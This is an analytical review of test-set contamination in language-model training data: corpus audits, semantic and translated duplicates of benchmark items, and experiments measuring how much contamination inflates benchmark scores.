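DCLM-baseline has the highest rates for the older benchmarks. It is nearly 13 times the size of the Pile and draws on a decade of crawls. An item counts if it occurs even once, so the rate can only rise as a corpus grows, even if the new pages are no more contaminated than the old ones. The newest benchmarks, AIME 2024 and GPQA, did not exist when DCLM-baseline's pages went online, and their questions first appear in the 2025 crawl.

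A new benchmark can contain old questions. MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, yet 5.9% of its items appear in the Pile, whose text dates from 2020 or earlier. Those questions were already online, many of them in MMLU or on MMLU's source websites.

SQuAD's figures for the Pile are surprisingly low. The stated method for reading tests is to search for the passage. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, and the Pile contains all of English Wikipedia, so it should contain most of the passages at least in part. Yet only 2.8% of the items are dirty and another 1.6% are suspicious (between 20% and 80% of their strings match). The developers may have searched for SQuAD's questions instead. A short question yields so few 50-character strings that usually all or none of them match, which would explain why so few items are suspicious. If they did, the 40.1% in DCLM-baseline is more serious than it seems, because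 the corpus contains the questions that SQuAD's annotators wrote and not just Wikipedia text.

The measured contamination of HellaSwag, which asks how a description of an everyday activity continues, depends heavily on the threshold. Of 1,000 items, none are dirty in DCLM-baseline but 341 are suspicious, probably because many of the descriptions come from the how-to website WikiHow. With a cut-off of 20% instead of 80%, HellaSwag would have been among the most contaminated benchmarks in the study rather than one of the cleanest. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, has 14 dirty items and 357 suspicious ones in the January crawl. Many of these puzzles follow templates, so a page that quotes one also partly matches many others.

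WinoGrande is clean in both audits. Crowd workers wrote its sentences from scratch, so there was no source text to match. Its format may also contribute, because each sentence has a blank where a name or noun belongs, and a web page with the blank filled in would not be an exact match.

### How test items get onto the web

Dodge and colleagues distinguish two ways in which test items enter a crawl. Either the benchmark's creators took the text from the web, or someone uploaded the benchmark after they had finished it. *Infini-gram mini* gives a finer list of four, based on pages behind individual matches:

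- **The benchmark came from the web.** AIME 2024 copies a published exam. SWE-bench, a programming test, uses real bug reports and their fixes, and a site that records changes to software projects contains the text of one of its items.
- **Someone made a new dataset or quiz from the benchmark.** Most of the GSM8K matches in the January 2025 crawl come from a dataset on Hugging Face that tests whether models can spot mistakes. It repeats GSM8K's questions but gives faulty working and a wrong final answer.
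- **Someone quoted an item as an example.** A blog post about GPQA reprints a sample question with permission. A BIG-Bench Hard item appears in the edit history of a file on Hugging Face, where a developer had used it as an example in a prompt.
- **The item coincides with another online source.** Multiple-choice questions from MMLU also occur on websites with practice questions in the same subjects.

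A benchmark's creators can address the middle two by withholding the test set or asking people not to quote it, but they can't remove an exam that thousands of students have already discussed online. Dodge and colleagues suggest having people write new questions as needed, since a crawl is less likely to have collected them already, but this helps only until someone posts the questions. People wrote GSM8K's problems, and the Pile and DCLM-baseline contain at most a trace of them, but the 2025 crawls contain more.

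The damage a match can do depends partly on whether the answer appears with it. Infini-gram mini used GPT-4o-mini to sort the dirty items into four types, based on a short extract around each match. A few items in each corpus are unaccounted for.

| What the extract contains | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and its exact answer | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58.0% |
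| The question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| The question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

About 85% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline come with an answer, and 1% are false alarms. The figure for the January crawl is lower partly because that crawl includes the GSM8K dataset with wrong answers. A model that memorised those pages would presumably do worse on GSM8K.

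The percentages combine all 24 benchmarks, so they may not hold for any particular one. Four benchmarks (SQuAD, MMLU and the two parts of ARC) account for over three-quarters of DCLM-baseline's dirty items.

### Why one month's crawl differs from the next

Infini-gram mini's developers also run an online bulletin, *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which covers the six crawls from January to June 2025. Some of the contamination rates it reports hardly change from month to month, while others jump.

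| Benchmark | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.5% | 9.0% | 12.1% | 11.5% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 7.4% | 8.8% | 8.6% | 7.2% | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| OpenbookQA | 14.6% | 30.2% | 13.2% | 13.4% | 13.2% | 12.2% |
| SQuAD | 2.7% | 33.0% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| GSM8K | 5.0% | 0.8% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 7.3% |
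| MGSM | 5.6% | 1.6% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 72.8% | 6.0% |

GSM8K's rate rose from 0.7% in April to 74.2% in May, then fell to 7.3% in June. The bulletin does not explain the jump, but the rate for MGSM, which consists of 250 GSM8K questions in English and in translation, rose to almost the same level in May. The crawler must therefore have found pages with about three-quarters of GSM8K's test questions, spread evenly across the set. All 1,319 questions fit in a file of a few hundred kilobytes. Common Crawl visits a different selection of pages each month, so it could have fetched one such file in May and missed it in April and June.

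The March crawl shows a different pattern, containing 89 of MGSM's 250 questions (35.6%) and about 91 of GSM8K's 1,319 (6.9%). Those 89 questions are also in GSM8K and would alone give it a rate of 6.7%, so the source was probably a page or file with part of MGSM, not a copy of GSM8K.

The rates for SQuAD and OpenbookQA both rose in February, as did those for MATH-500 (from 0.6% to 7.8%) and Social IQa (from 0.2% to 4.4%), which are not in the table. These four benchmarks have little in common except that the same websites host them, so the crawler may have collected a batch of pages from one of those sites.

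MMLU's steadier rate suggests that its questions are scattered over many unconnected quiz and study pages, enough of which turn up in every crawl. A developer would have to find a large number of these pages to remove MMLU, whereas deleting a handful of documents might have removed most of GSM8K from the May crawl.

An audit of one month's crawl is a poor guide to the next month's. A corpus that combines many crawls contains every benchmark item in any of them, unless a filter removes it. Someone who checked only the April crawl would conclude that GSM8K was almost clean, but a corpus built from the unfiltered April and May crawls would contain at least 74% of it.

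Small differences between rates mean little. For GSM8K in the January crawl, the bulletin gives 5.0%, while *Infini-gram mini* gives 5.5% in one table and 7.6% (76 of 1,000 items) in another. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its rise from 6.7% to 40% is a change from 2 problems to 12.

### Few documents, many test items

Developers who remove test items from their corpora often report much less contamination. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline for cleaning web text and the corpus they built with it from two Common Crawl snapshots from late 2025. They used the decon tool to search about 62 million documents (60 billion tokens) for items from nine benchmarks. It matched 243 documents, about four per million, which they call negligible.

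| Benchmark | Matching documents | Test items matched |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 117 | 322 |
| HellaSwag | 73 | 82 |
| ARC-Challenge | 23 | 29 |
| ARC-Easy | 21 | 37 |
| CommonsenseQA | 9 | 34 |
| PIQA | 7 | 8 |
| WinoGrande | 3 | 3 |
| Social IQa | 1 | 1 |
| OpenbookQA | 1 | 1 |

The 243 documents cover 517 test items. The document column adds up to 255 because some documents match more than one benchmark. The 322 MMLU matches are about 2.3% of the 14,042 questions in its test set. That contamination rate is low, but it is thousands of times higher than four in a million.

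The two figures differ so much because one is a share of the corpus and the other is a share of the benchmark, which is tiny by comparison. If every MMLU question were in the FLUX corpus, each on a separate page, those pages would make up only 0.02% of the documents. It would actually take fewer pages, because quizzes and study guides contain many questions each. The 117 documents that matched MMLU contain almost three of its questions each on average, and the RedPajama figure for COPA could be due to a single document out of 930 million. So even if only a small share of documents is contaminated, any share of the benchmark, up to all of it, could be in the corpus.

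Gowtham and colleagues had a particular reason to check for contamination, because filters like theirs favour pages that pose a question and answer it, and such pages are more likely than most to contain a test item. Their pipeline keeps a page if either of two classifiers selects it. They trained one to recognise pages that resemble the benchmarks' own training questions. The other comes from DCLM, whose developers trained it on instructions with model answers and on posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The DCLM filter may be another reason for DCLM-baseline's high contamination rates, although the audits don't show how much it contributed.

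HellaSwag and WinoGrande have matches in FLUX, although infini-gram mini found no dirty items from either in DCLM-baseline. The decon tool tolerates small edits, so it can find copies an exact search would miss.

The choice of method matters even more when auditors count documents. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, checked web pages from FineWeb for shared n-grams and found 841 contaminated documents per billion tokens. FLUX's figure works out at about 4 per billion. Both corpora consist of filtered English web pages, so the text is unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference. The matching rules and the choice of benchmarks are more likely causes. Niklaus and colleagues evaluate their models on benchmarks including SQuAD and DROP, which take their passages from Wikipedia. A rule that counted those passages would flag many harmless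 pages.

The researchers mainly studied synthetic text. They had small language models rewrite web pages as mathematics problems, FAQs, tables and tutorials, then trained other models on a mix of the rewritten text and ordinary web text. Some of these models far outperformed a model trained on DCLM's data, in one case by almost 19 points on SQuAD, so the researchers wanted to rule out leaked test items as the cause. The rewritten text had 735 contaminated documents per billion tokens, 13% fewer than its web source.

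This makes it unlikely that extra verbatim copies caused the gains. It also eases the worry that the model rewriting the pages might insert test questions memorised from its own training. However, rewriting a page breaks up its n-grams whether or not it contains a test question, so some decrease was to be expected. A test question that the model paraphrased would no longer be counted, but it would still be in the corpus.

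## Reworded and translated copies of test items

A semantic duplicate is a training text that poses the same problem as a test item in different words. To count those that string searches miss, an auditor has to decide when two differently worded problems are the same, and researchers disagree about the criteria.

### When two problems are the same

| Case | Test item | Training text |
|---|---|---|
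| Paraphrase | How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11? | How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11? |
| Translation | Sort a Python dictionary by value | A Python snippet that does this, with the task stated in Chinese |
| Different numbers | Two numbers have a sum of 25 and a difference of 11. Which is the larger? | The same question with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19 |
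| Same algorithm, different story | Find the stretch of a string of 0s and 1s with the largest surplus of 0s | Find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum |
| More general problem | Cut a polygonal cake into as many triangles as possible, using only the corners already chosen | The same, but with the option of choosing extra corners |
| Similar topic | Is every group of order *p*² Abelian? | Does every group of order 42 have a normal subgroup of order 7? |

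Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, argued that paraphrases and translations are contamination. They found the first pair in the table in the MATH benchmark, whose official training set contains reworded versions of 79 of its 5,000 test problems. They left open whether problems that differ only in their numbers also count. Yoneda and colleagues do count them, and call them "template leakage". In the example above, which they found in FineWeb-Edu, the worked solution immediately follows the question, so a model that learned it would only have to put in new numbers.

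Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use a broader definition, in which a training text is a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the text is enough to solve the item. This covers every pair in the table except the last. The definition is also directional, so the harder cake problem is a duplicate of the easier one, but not the reverse.

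The word "enough" is hard to apply. In the fourth pair, replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the test item into the training problem. A programmer who knows how to find the largest sum still has to notice this substitution, and the test item may be meant to measure that skill.

Even when a training problem is more general than the test item in some respect, its solution may not work on the test item. One item from CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems, asks for a count of certain pairs in a list of up to 500,000 numbers. The matching training text allows a wider variety of lists but only up to 100,000 numbers, so a program that is fast enough for the training problem may be too slow for the test item. A model can also learn a wrong answer from a duplicate. The training text for the cake problem includes a program that reports four triangles for an octagon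 with corners 1, 2, 5 and 6 chosen, when only two are possible. The text still counted as a duplicate because the definition covers only the problem, not the solution.

### Where practice becomes contamination

Students who work through past papers are not cheating, and a model that has read many arithmetic problems should be better at arithmetic. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no agreed definition of contamination. The proposed definitions differ mainly in how much of this kind of practice they count as contamination.

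*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) uses one of the broadest definitions of contamination. It includes any related text sufficient to point a model towards the correct answer, such as discussions and fragments of solutions. For a test of factual knowledge, this could include a good textbook.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats exposure to a benchmark's training examples as a milder form of contamination than exposure to the test items. A model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K may have to reason through the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may only be completing a familiar pattern. There is no obvious number of examples at which this exposure becomes a problem.

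*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (Yao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) defines contamination as a model gaining knowledge of the test that does not generalise. This definition captures why contamination matters, but an auditor who has only the corpus cannot apply it, because it depends on what a model learned.

*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) compares models pretrained on altered copies of test items with models pretrained on other text from the same domain. In many cases the altered copies helped no more than the other text did, but some kinds helped more. Only the gain beyond what same-domain text provides is clearly unfair, and measuring it requires training models as well as searching a corpus.

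### Early searches for reworded items

Yang and colleagues first showed that training on reworded test items could raise benchmark scores. They had a language model rewrite test questions until an n-gram filter no longer caught them, then fine-tuned Llama 2 13B (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) using the rewritten questions. Its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. They trained the MMLU model on the reworded test 16 times, so the result shows the effect concentrated exposure can have, not the effect of a few copies in a web corpus.

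To find such items in real data, they used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. For each test item, they retrieved the most similar training texts and had GPT-4 judge whether any of them was a rewording. Similarity alone was not reliable because a threshold low enough to catch paraphrases in sociology would also flag many unrelated questions in abstract algebra, which can be very similar to each other.

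Yang and colleagues applied this method mainly to HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Training data searched | HumanEval items with a reworded copy |
|---|---|
| The Stack, 4 GB sample | 31 (18.9%) |
| StarCoder's training data, 2.4 GB sample | 26 (15.9%) |
| CodeAlpaca, a synthetic fine-tuning set | 21 (12.8%) |
| RedPajama, 16 GB sample of its GitHub code | 14 (8.5%) |

The samples are small parts of the corpora, so the full corpora probably contain more matches. But some of the matches are standard exercises. The RedPajama example is a short function that converts a number to another base, which many programmers have written without seeing HumanEval.

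Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, compared solutions instead of questions. They found the 500 passages of code closest in spelling to each benchmark solution, then ran them through a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names. Counting only perfect scores on either measure, they found 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions in the Pile and 18.9% in The Stack. For MBPP, a set of short beginner Python problems, the figures were 3.6% and 20.8%. The matches in The Stack remained even though its builders had already used string matching to remove both benchmarks.

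This method misses solutions that use a different approach, and similar code does not always mean a similar problem. For example, a solution that checks whether all the numbers in a list are different scored 93 out of 100 for similarity to a function that checks a property of a graph.

### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 GB of text, compared with 23 GB for Yang and colleagues. Their sample contained a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of the post-training data used to turn the base model into an assistant. The post-training data includes example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and prompts for reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good answers.

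They embedded passages of 50 to 2,048 tokens and compared each with every test item by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each item in MBPP and CodeForces, the researchers took 100 of the most similar passages from each of five datasets and had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each was a semantic duplicate. Gemini 3 Pro then checked the pairs Flash had flagged. Almost no pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of those above 0.8.

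All 257 MBPP items had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces items. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. The search found no duplicates for MuSR, a test that includes long murder mysteries generated from a logical plan.

Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to test the first judge. It recognised at least 96% of the exact and equivalent problems. When the training problem was more general than the test item, it missed 30.4% of duplicates for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. In every category, it wrongly classified at most 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates.

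The reported share of items with at least one duplicate may be too high, although the researchers conclude that their figures are lower bounds. Each item had up to 500 candidates, so even a low rate of false alarms could affect many items. If the two judges together wrongly accepted one pair in 500, 63% of items with no duplicates would appear to have one. The judge made no false alarms on the 46 CodeForces pairs that the researchers had labelled related or unrelated, but 46 pairs are too few to rule out a rate of one in 500.

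The MBPP result is reliable, since about 90% of its items had a duplicate as their closest match. For CodeForces, the share was only 28.4%, a more cautious minimum than 75.9%. But the search skipped 99% of the pretraining data, which must contain many more duplicates of items from both benchmarks.

The results also depend on the broad definition. A language model sorted 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by type:

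| Type of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly verbatim | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Same algorithm, different problem | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Less than a third of these pairs are copies, paraphrases or translations. Many MBPP items, such as finding the volume of a sphere, are also so basic that any large collection of code will contain them. Their presence is more a reason not to use MBPP to measure reasoning than evidence of a leak.

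### What the filters missed

Spiesberger and colleagues ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs to see how many each would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram match | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own method | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's method | 0.78% | 0.04% |
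| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These rates are low partly because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data, which probably removed the copies that were easiest to catch. But most developers rely on similar filters. Of nine model reports that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, only Gemini 2.5's mentioned comparing texts by meaning, and it did not explain how.

Comparing meanings is easier for small datasets. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 evaluation items using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. That makes about five million possible pairs, far fewer than for a pretraining corpus.

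The search also found copies that ordinary string matching should have caught. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver works out, for example, who lives in which house. At least 49.5% of its puzzles appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, including at least 70% of those with grids of 4×4 or larger. Olmo 3's developers had reported that the model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage of training. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase, although the score had already risen by 10.4 points in the previous stage, where they found no copies. The developers have since corrected the data.

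### Training on duplicates

To measure how duplicates affect benchmark scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or newly written semantic duplicates of one half, then tested it on the original items in both halves. If a model had only memorised items, its score should rise only on the half it had seen. They also tested each model on a control benchmark from a related area, where its score should rise if it had gained a broader skill.

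| Benchmark and training text | Score before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
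| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

For MuSR, the semantic duplicates were new stories based on the test items' logical plans, some with parts of the plan changed. They raised the score by over 20 points on both halves, as much as exact copies did. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because the model improves on the whole benchmark but not on related ones. Paraphrases hardly changed ZebraLogic scores, but Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles, so the "unseen" half was not really unseen.

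The control benchmarks are too weak to show that the gains were shallow. MuSR's control is TrueDetective, another set of mysteries. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing would score about 24%. A test that hard might not show a real improvement. ZebraLogic's control, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. The best-matched control is HumanEval, used for MBPP. The semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, more than they raised the MBPP score, which looks like ordinary learning.

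Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the most similar corpus passages that were not duplicates, which barely changed its MuSR score. They infer that the gains came from duplication rather than a shared topic. But even the closest of these passages were not much like MuSR. A better comparison would be new murder mysteries from the same generator that don't reuse the test items' plans. Scores rose as much on the unseen half as on the seen half, which suggests that new mysteries might have raised the score as much as duplicates did.

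The training examples also included step-by-step reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on MuSR. Olmo 3 scored about 82% instead of 86% when a weaker model wrote the reasoning, so part of the gain came from using a stronger model to write it.

A second experiment used a smaller dose. About 40% of the MBPP candidates drawn from the most similar 0.1% of passages were duplicates, which implies that roughly 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given item. Spiesberger and colleagues applied this rate to MuSR. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, the models had these scores on the other 125 items:

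| Model | No MuSR text | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points on items the models had not trained on. The gain is statistically significant for all three models, but the evidence is weakest for Olmo 3. It showed no gain after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained without MuSR text got worse.

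Spiesberger and colleagues describe the rate as natural, but it comes from MBPP, whose simple problems are very common. MuSR's natural rate in the data they searched was zero, and CodeForces items had only a few duplicates each. The experiment shows that scores on the rest of a benchmark can rise by about 10 points when 5% of a fine-tuning set resembles that benchmark, but it doesn't establish that published scores are inflated by that much.

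Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a more basic objection, which is that developers may want to include every common task in training, and that a model trained on them all is useful even if it generalises poorly. In that case, a benchmark score still measures how well the model does familiar tasks, but it is poor evidence of how well it does unfamiliar ones.

### Copies in other languages

N-gram searches cannot find translated test items, but a model can still learn from them. Yao and colleagues trained two models on translations of three English benchmarks into seven languages, then tested them on the English originals. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score rose from 63.8% to 80.6% after training on the Spanish version, but only to 66.2% after training on the Japanese version. European languages generally had a larger effect than Asian ones, perhaps because they share more word fragments with English.

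Translation also hid the exposure from tests of the model itself. One test checks whether a model can reproduce a question's answer options word for word. On MMLU, Llama 3 scored 10% on this test before the extra training, 73% after training on the English questions, and under 5% after training on any translation.

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small models on English data mixed with 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test items in Arabic. English MMLU scores rose with each increase:

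| Model | No Arabic test items | All Arabic test items |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |

Two detection methods that use only English mostly failed to reveal the exposure. One looks for unusually confident predictions and did worse than chance on MMLU for every model. The other checks whether a model has memorized the original position of an answer option, and it gave a strong signal only for Llama. Abbas and colleagues did not report how either method performed on models trained on the English test items, so their experiment alone cannot show that translation caused the failure. The comparison by Yao and colleagues is stronger evidence on that point.

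The score gains also have other possible explanations. The Arabic items were added to a fixed amount of English data, so the models that saw more Arabic also had more training, as Abbas and colleagues point out. Gemma's scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. On XQuAD, which provides a passage containing the answer, two models improved steadily, but Mistral's score fell from 30.2 to 11.4.

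Abbas and colleagues propose asking each question in English, Arabic and French and measuring how often a model gives the same answer in all three. After full exposure, agreement rose from 27% to 85% for Gemma but only from 24% to 31% for Mistral, which had gained the most on MMLU. High agreement can also mean that a model simply knows the answer, so the method cannot prove contamination.

None of this shows how common translated test items are. They made up under 2% of the duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found, but those duplicates were programming problems in a mostly English corpus. Translated copies may be more common for benchmarks with ready-made translations, such as the GSM8K questions in MGSM.

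## How far contamination distorts benchmark scores

Infini-gram mini found 27.7% of MMLU's items largely intact in DCLM-baseline, but this alone does not show that a model trained on the corpus has an inflated MMLU score. The score is inflated only if four conditions hold, and a corpus search provides evidence mainly about the first.

### From a contamination rate to an inflated score

| Premise | What would show it to be false |
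|---|---|
| The corpus contained the test item and its answer | The matching page has only the item's source passage, an unrelated text or a wrong answer |
| The model trained on that page | The developer used only part of the corpus, or a later filter removed the page |
| The model retained what it learned from the page | The finished model predicts the item's text no better than that of similar items it never saw |
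| Retention changed the model's answer | A model trained on the same data without the item answers it just as well |

Even a very close match can fail to meet the first condition. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) compared the images in SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans, with 1.85 million figures from medical papers. One image-comparison model found an extremely similar figure for 19.8% of SLAKE's test images, and another found one for 4.2%. The researchers looked at all 20 images their strict threshold had flagged. With at most one exception, the matching figure showed a different patient from the same angle. Any effect on the probability that models assigned to the right answers was smaller than the ordinary variation between models.

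Suppose, though, that all four premises hold. Let *c* be the share of items that are contaminated, *a* the accuracy the model would have had without contamination, and *r* its accuracy on the contaminated items after seeing them. The inflation is

$$c(r-a)\le c(1-a)$$

If 27.7% of a benchmark's items are contaminated and a model would get 70% of those items right without contamination, contamination can add at most 8.3 percentage points to its score. That maximum requires the model to get every contaminated item right. If it gets 90% of them right, contamination adds 5.5 points.

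Readers usually know the published score, *S*, but not *a*, the accuracy without contamination. Rearranging the formula shows that *a* is at least (*S* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). For a published score of 90%, this lower bound is 86.2% if *c* is 27.7%, but only 61.2% if *c* is 74.2%, GSM8K's rate in the May 2025 crawl.

These limits depend on two assumptions. The first is that the model would have scored *a* on the contaminated items too. If those items were the hardest in the benchmark, the inflation in the first example could reach 27.7 points. The second is that contamination has no effect on the remaining items, but the evidence on semantic duplicates casts doubt on this. Halfway through one experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on duplicates of half a benchmark scored 15.0 points higher than an uncontaminated model on that half and 12.6 points higher on the other. Based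 on the 15.0 points, the formula would have given an overall gain of 7.5 points, but the actual gain was 13.8.

### What happens when researchers insert test items

The hardest premise to check is that retention changed an answer, because this requires a comparison with items or models that had no exposure. Researchers therefore deliberately add test items to training data. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) added film review sentences, labelled by how positive they were, to the training data of BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in masked words. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* describes similar experiments with GPT-2. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted a mixture of seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set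 Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, used MATH, which requires a written solution.

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on translation tests and measured the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to a human translation.

| Inserted test | Model size | Training text | Copies of each item | Gain on the inserted items |
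|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT-base, 110 million parameters | 60 million tokens | 200 | Almost 40 points |
| Film reviews | BERT-base, 110 million | 600 million | 100 | Under 1 point |
| SQuAD | GPT-2, 124 million | 3.3 billion | 1 | 2.4 points |
| Seven benchmarks | 124 million | 2.5 billion | 4 | 6 points |
| Seven benchmarks | 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 4 | 16 points |
| Seven benchmarks | 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 144 | 43 points |
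| Translation | 1 billion | 325 billion | 1 to 100 | Up to about 9 BLEU |
| Translation | 8 billion | 325 billion | 1 to 100 | Up to 30 BLEU |
| MATH | 34 to 344 million | 0.7 to 7 billion | 10 or fewer | Almost none |
| MATH | 34 to 344 million | 0.7 to 7 billion | About 100 | Score jumps to near its maximum |

Larger models gained more from the same exposure. When Bordt and colleagues trained models on the same 7 billion tokens with four copies of each question, the 124-million-parameter model gained 5 points and the 1.6-billion-parameter model gained 20. In the translation experiments, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much as the smaller one on average.

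Kocyigit and colleagues found that translation scores rose consistently only when the training text included both the original sentences and their translations. The gain was largest when each pair was in the same format as the test, and smaller when the originals and translations were in separate documents. They also tested the models on the following year's translation tests, which they had not added to the training text. The gain was up to 26 BLEU larger on the tests they had added, so a general improvement in translation could not explain all of it.

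GPT-2's score on SQuAD rose by 0.7 points when the corpus contained the test's text alone and by 2.4 when it contained the answers too. A corpus match on a question without its answer is therefore weaker evidence of an inflated score, with exceptions such as a film-review test on which GPT-2 gained more from the text alone than from the text with answers.

Magar and Schwartz showed that a model can retain an answer without using it. They first measured how much better the pretrained model was at filling in labels it had seen than labels it had not. They then fine-tuned the model for the task and compared its scores on seen and unseen sentences. With 600 million tokens of Wikipedia in the training text, BERT-base was 15 points better at filling in the labels it had seen, but after fine-tuning it scored less than 1 point higher on the seen sentences than on the unseen ones.

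### How models forget test items

The amount of new text a model trains on after benchmark questions can matter more than the number of times those questions appeared. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions up to 144 times early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, then continued with clean text. After about 100 more tokens per parameter, the model did no better on the inserted questions than on others. That is five times the Chinchilla amount, which a 2022 study recommended as the best balance between model size and data. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, the forgetting levelled off before it was complete.

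*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a replication that also found forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after the same amount of further training.

Bordt and colleagues then added four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of a larger model, a partly trained OLMo-7B, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The model kept a gain of about 2 points on HellaSwag and PIQA, and no measurable gain on WinoGrande or ARC-Easy.

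Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each step. If γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and λ is the strength of the decay, the share of an update made at step *t*₁ that remains at step *t*₂ is

$$w=\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, for example, each step removes 0.003% of every earlier update, so about 5% of an update is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments with the 124-million-parameter model, forgetting was faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues therefore used the formula to estimate what share of their training data larger models had forgotten by the end of training. They concluded that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40%, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

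These are rough estimates. They assume that large models forget at least as fast as the formula predicts, and for Llama 3 the researchers had to assume the strength of the decay. An early update can also influence later ones after its own direct contribution has disappeared.

Inserting all the copies in one early stretch of training also makes forgetting look easier than it usually is. Bordt et al. and Kocyigit et al. both found that copies spread evenly through training had the largest lasting effect. Developers normally shuffle their data, so repeated test items would usually be spread out in this way.

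### Why the experiments disagree

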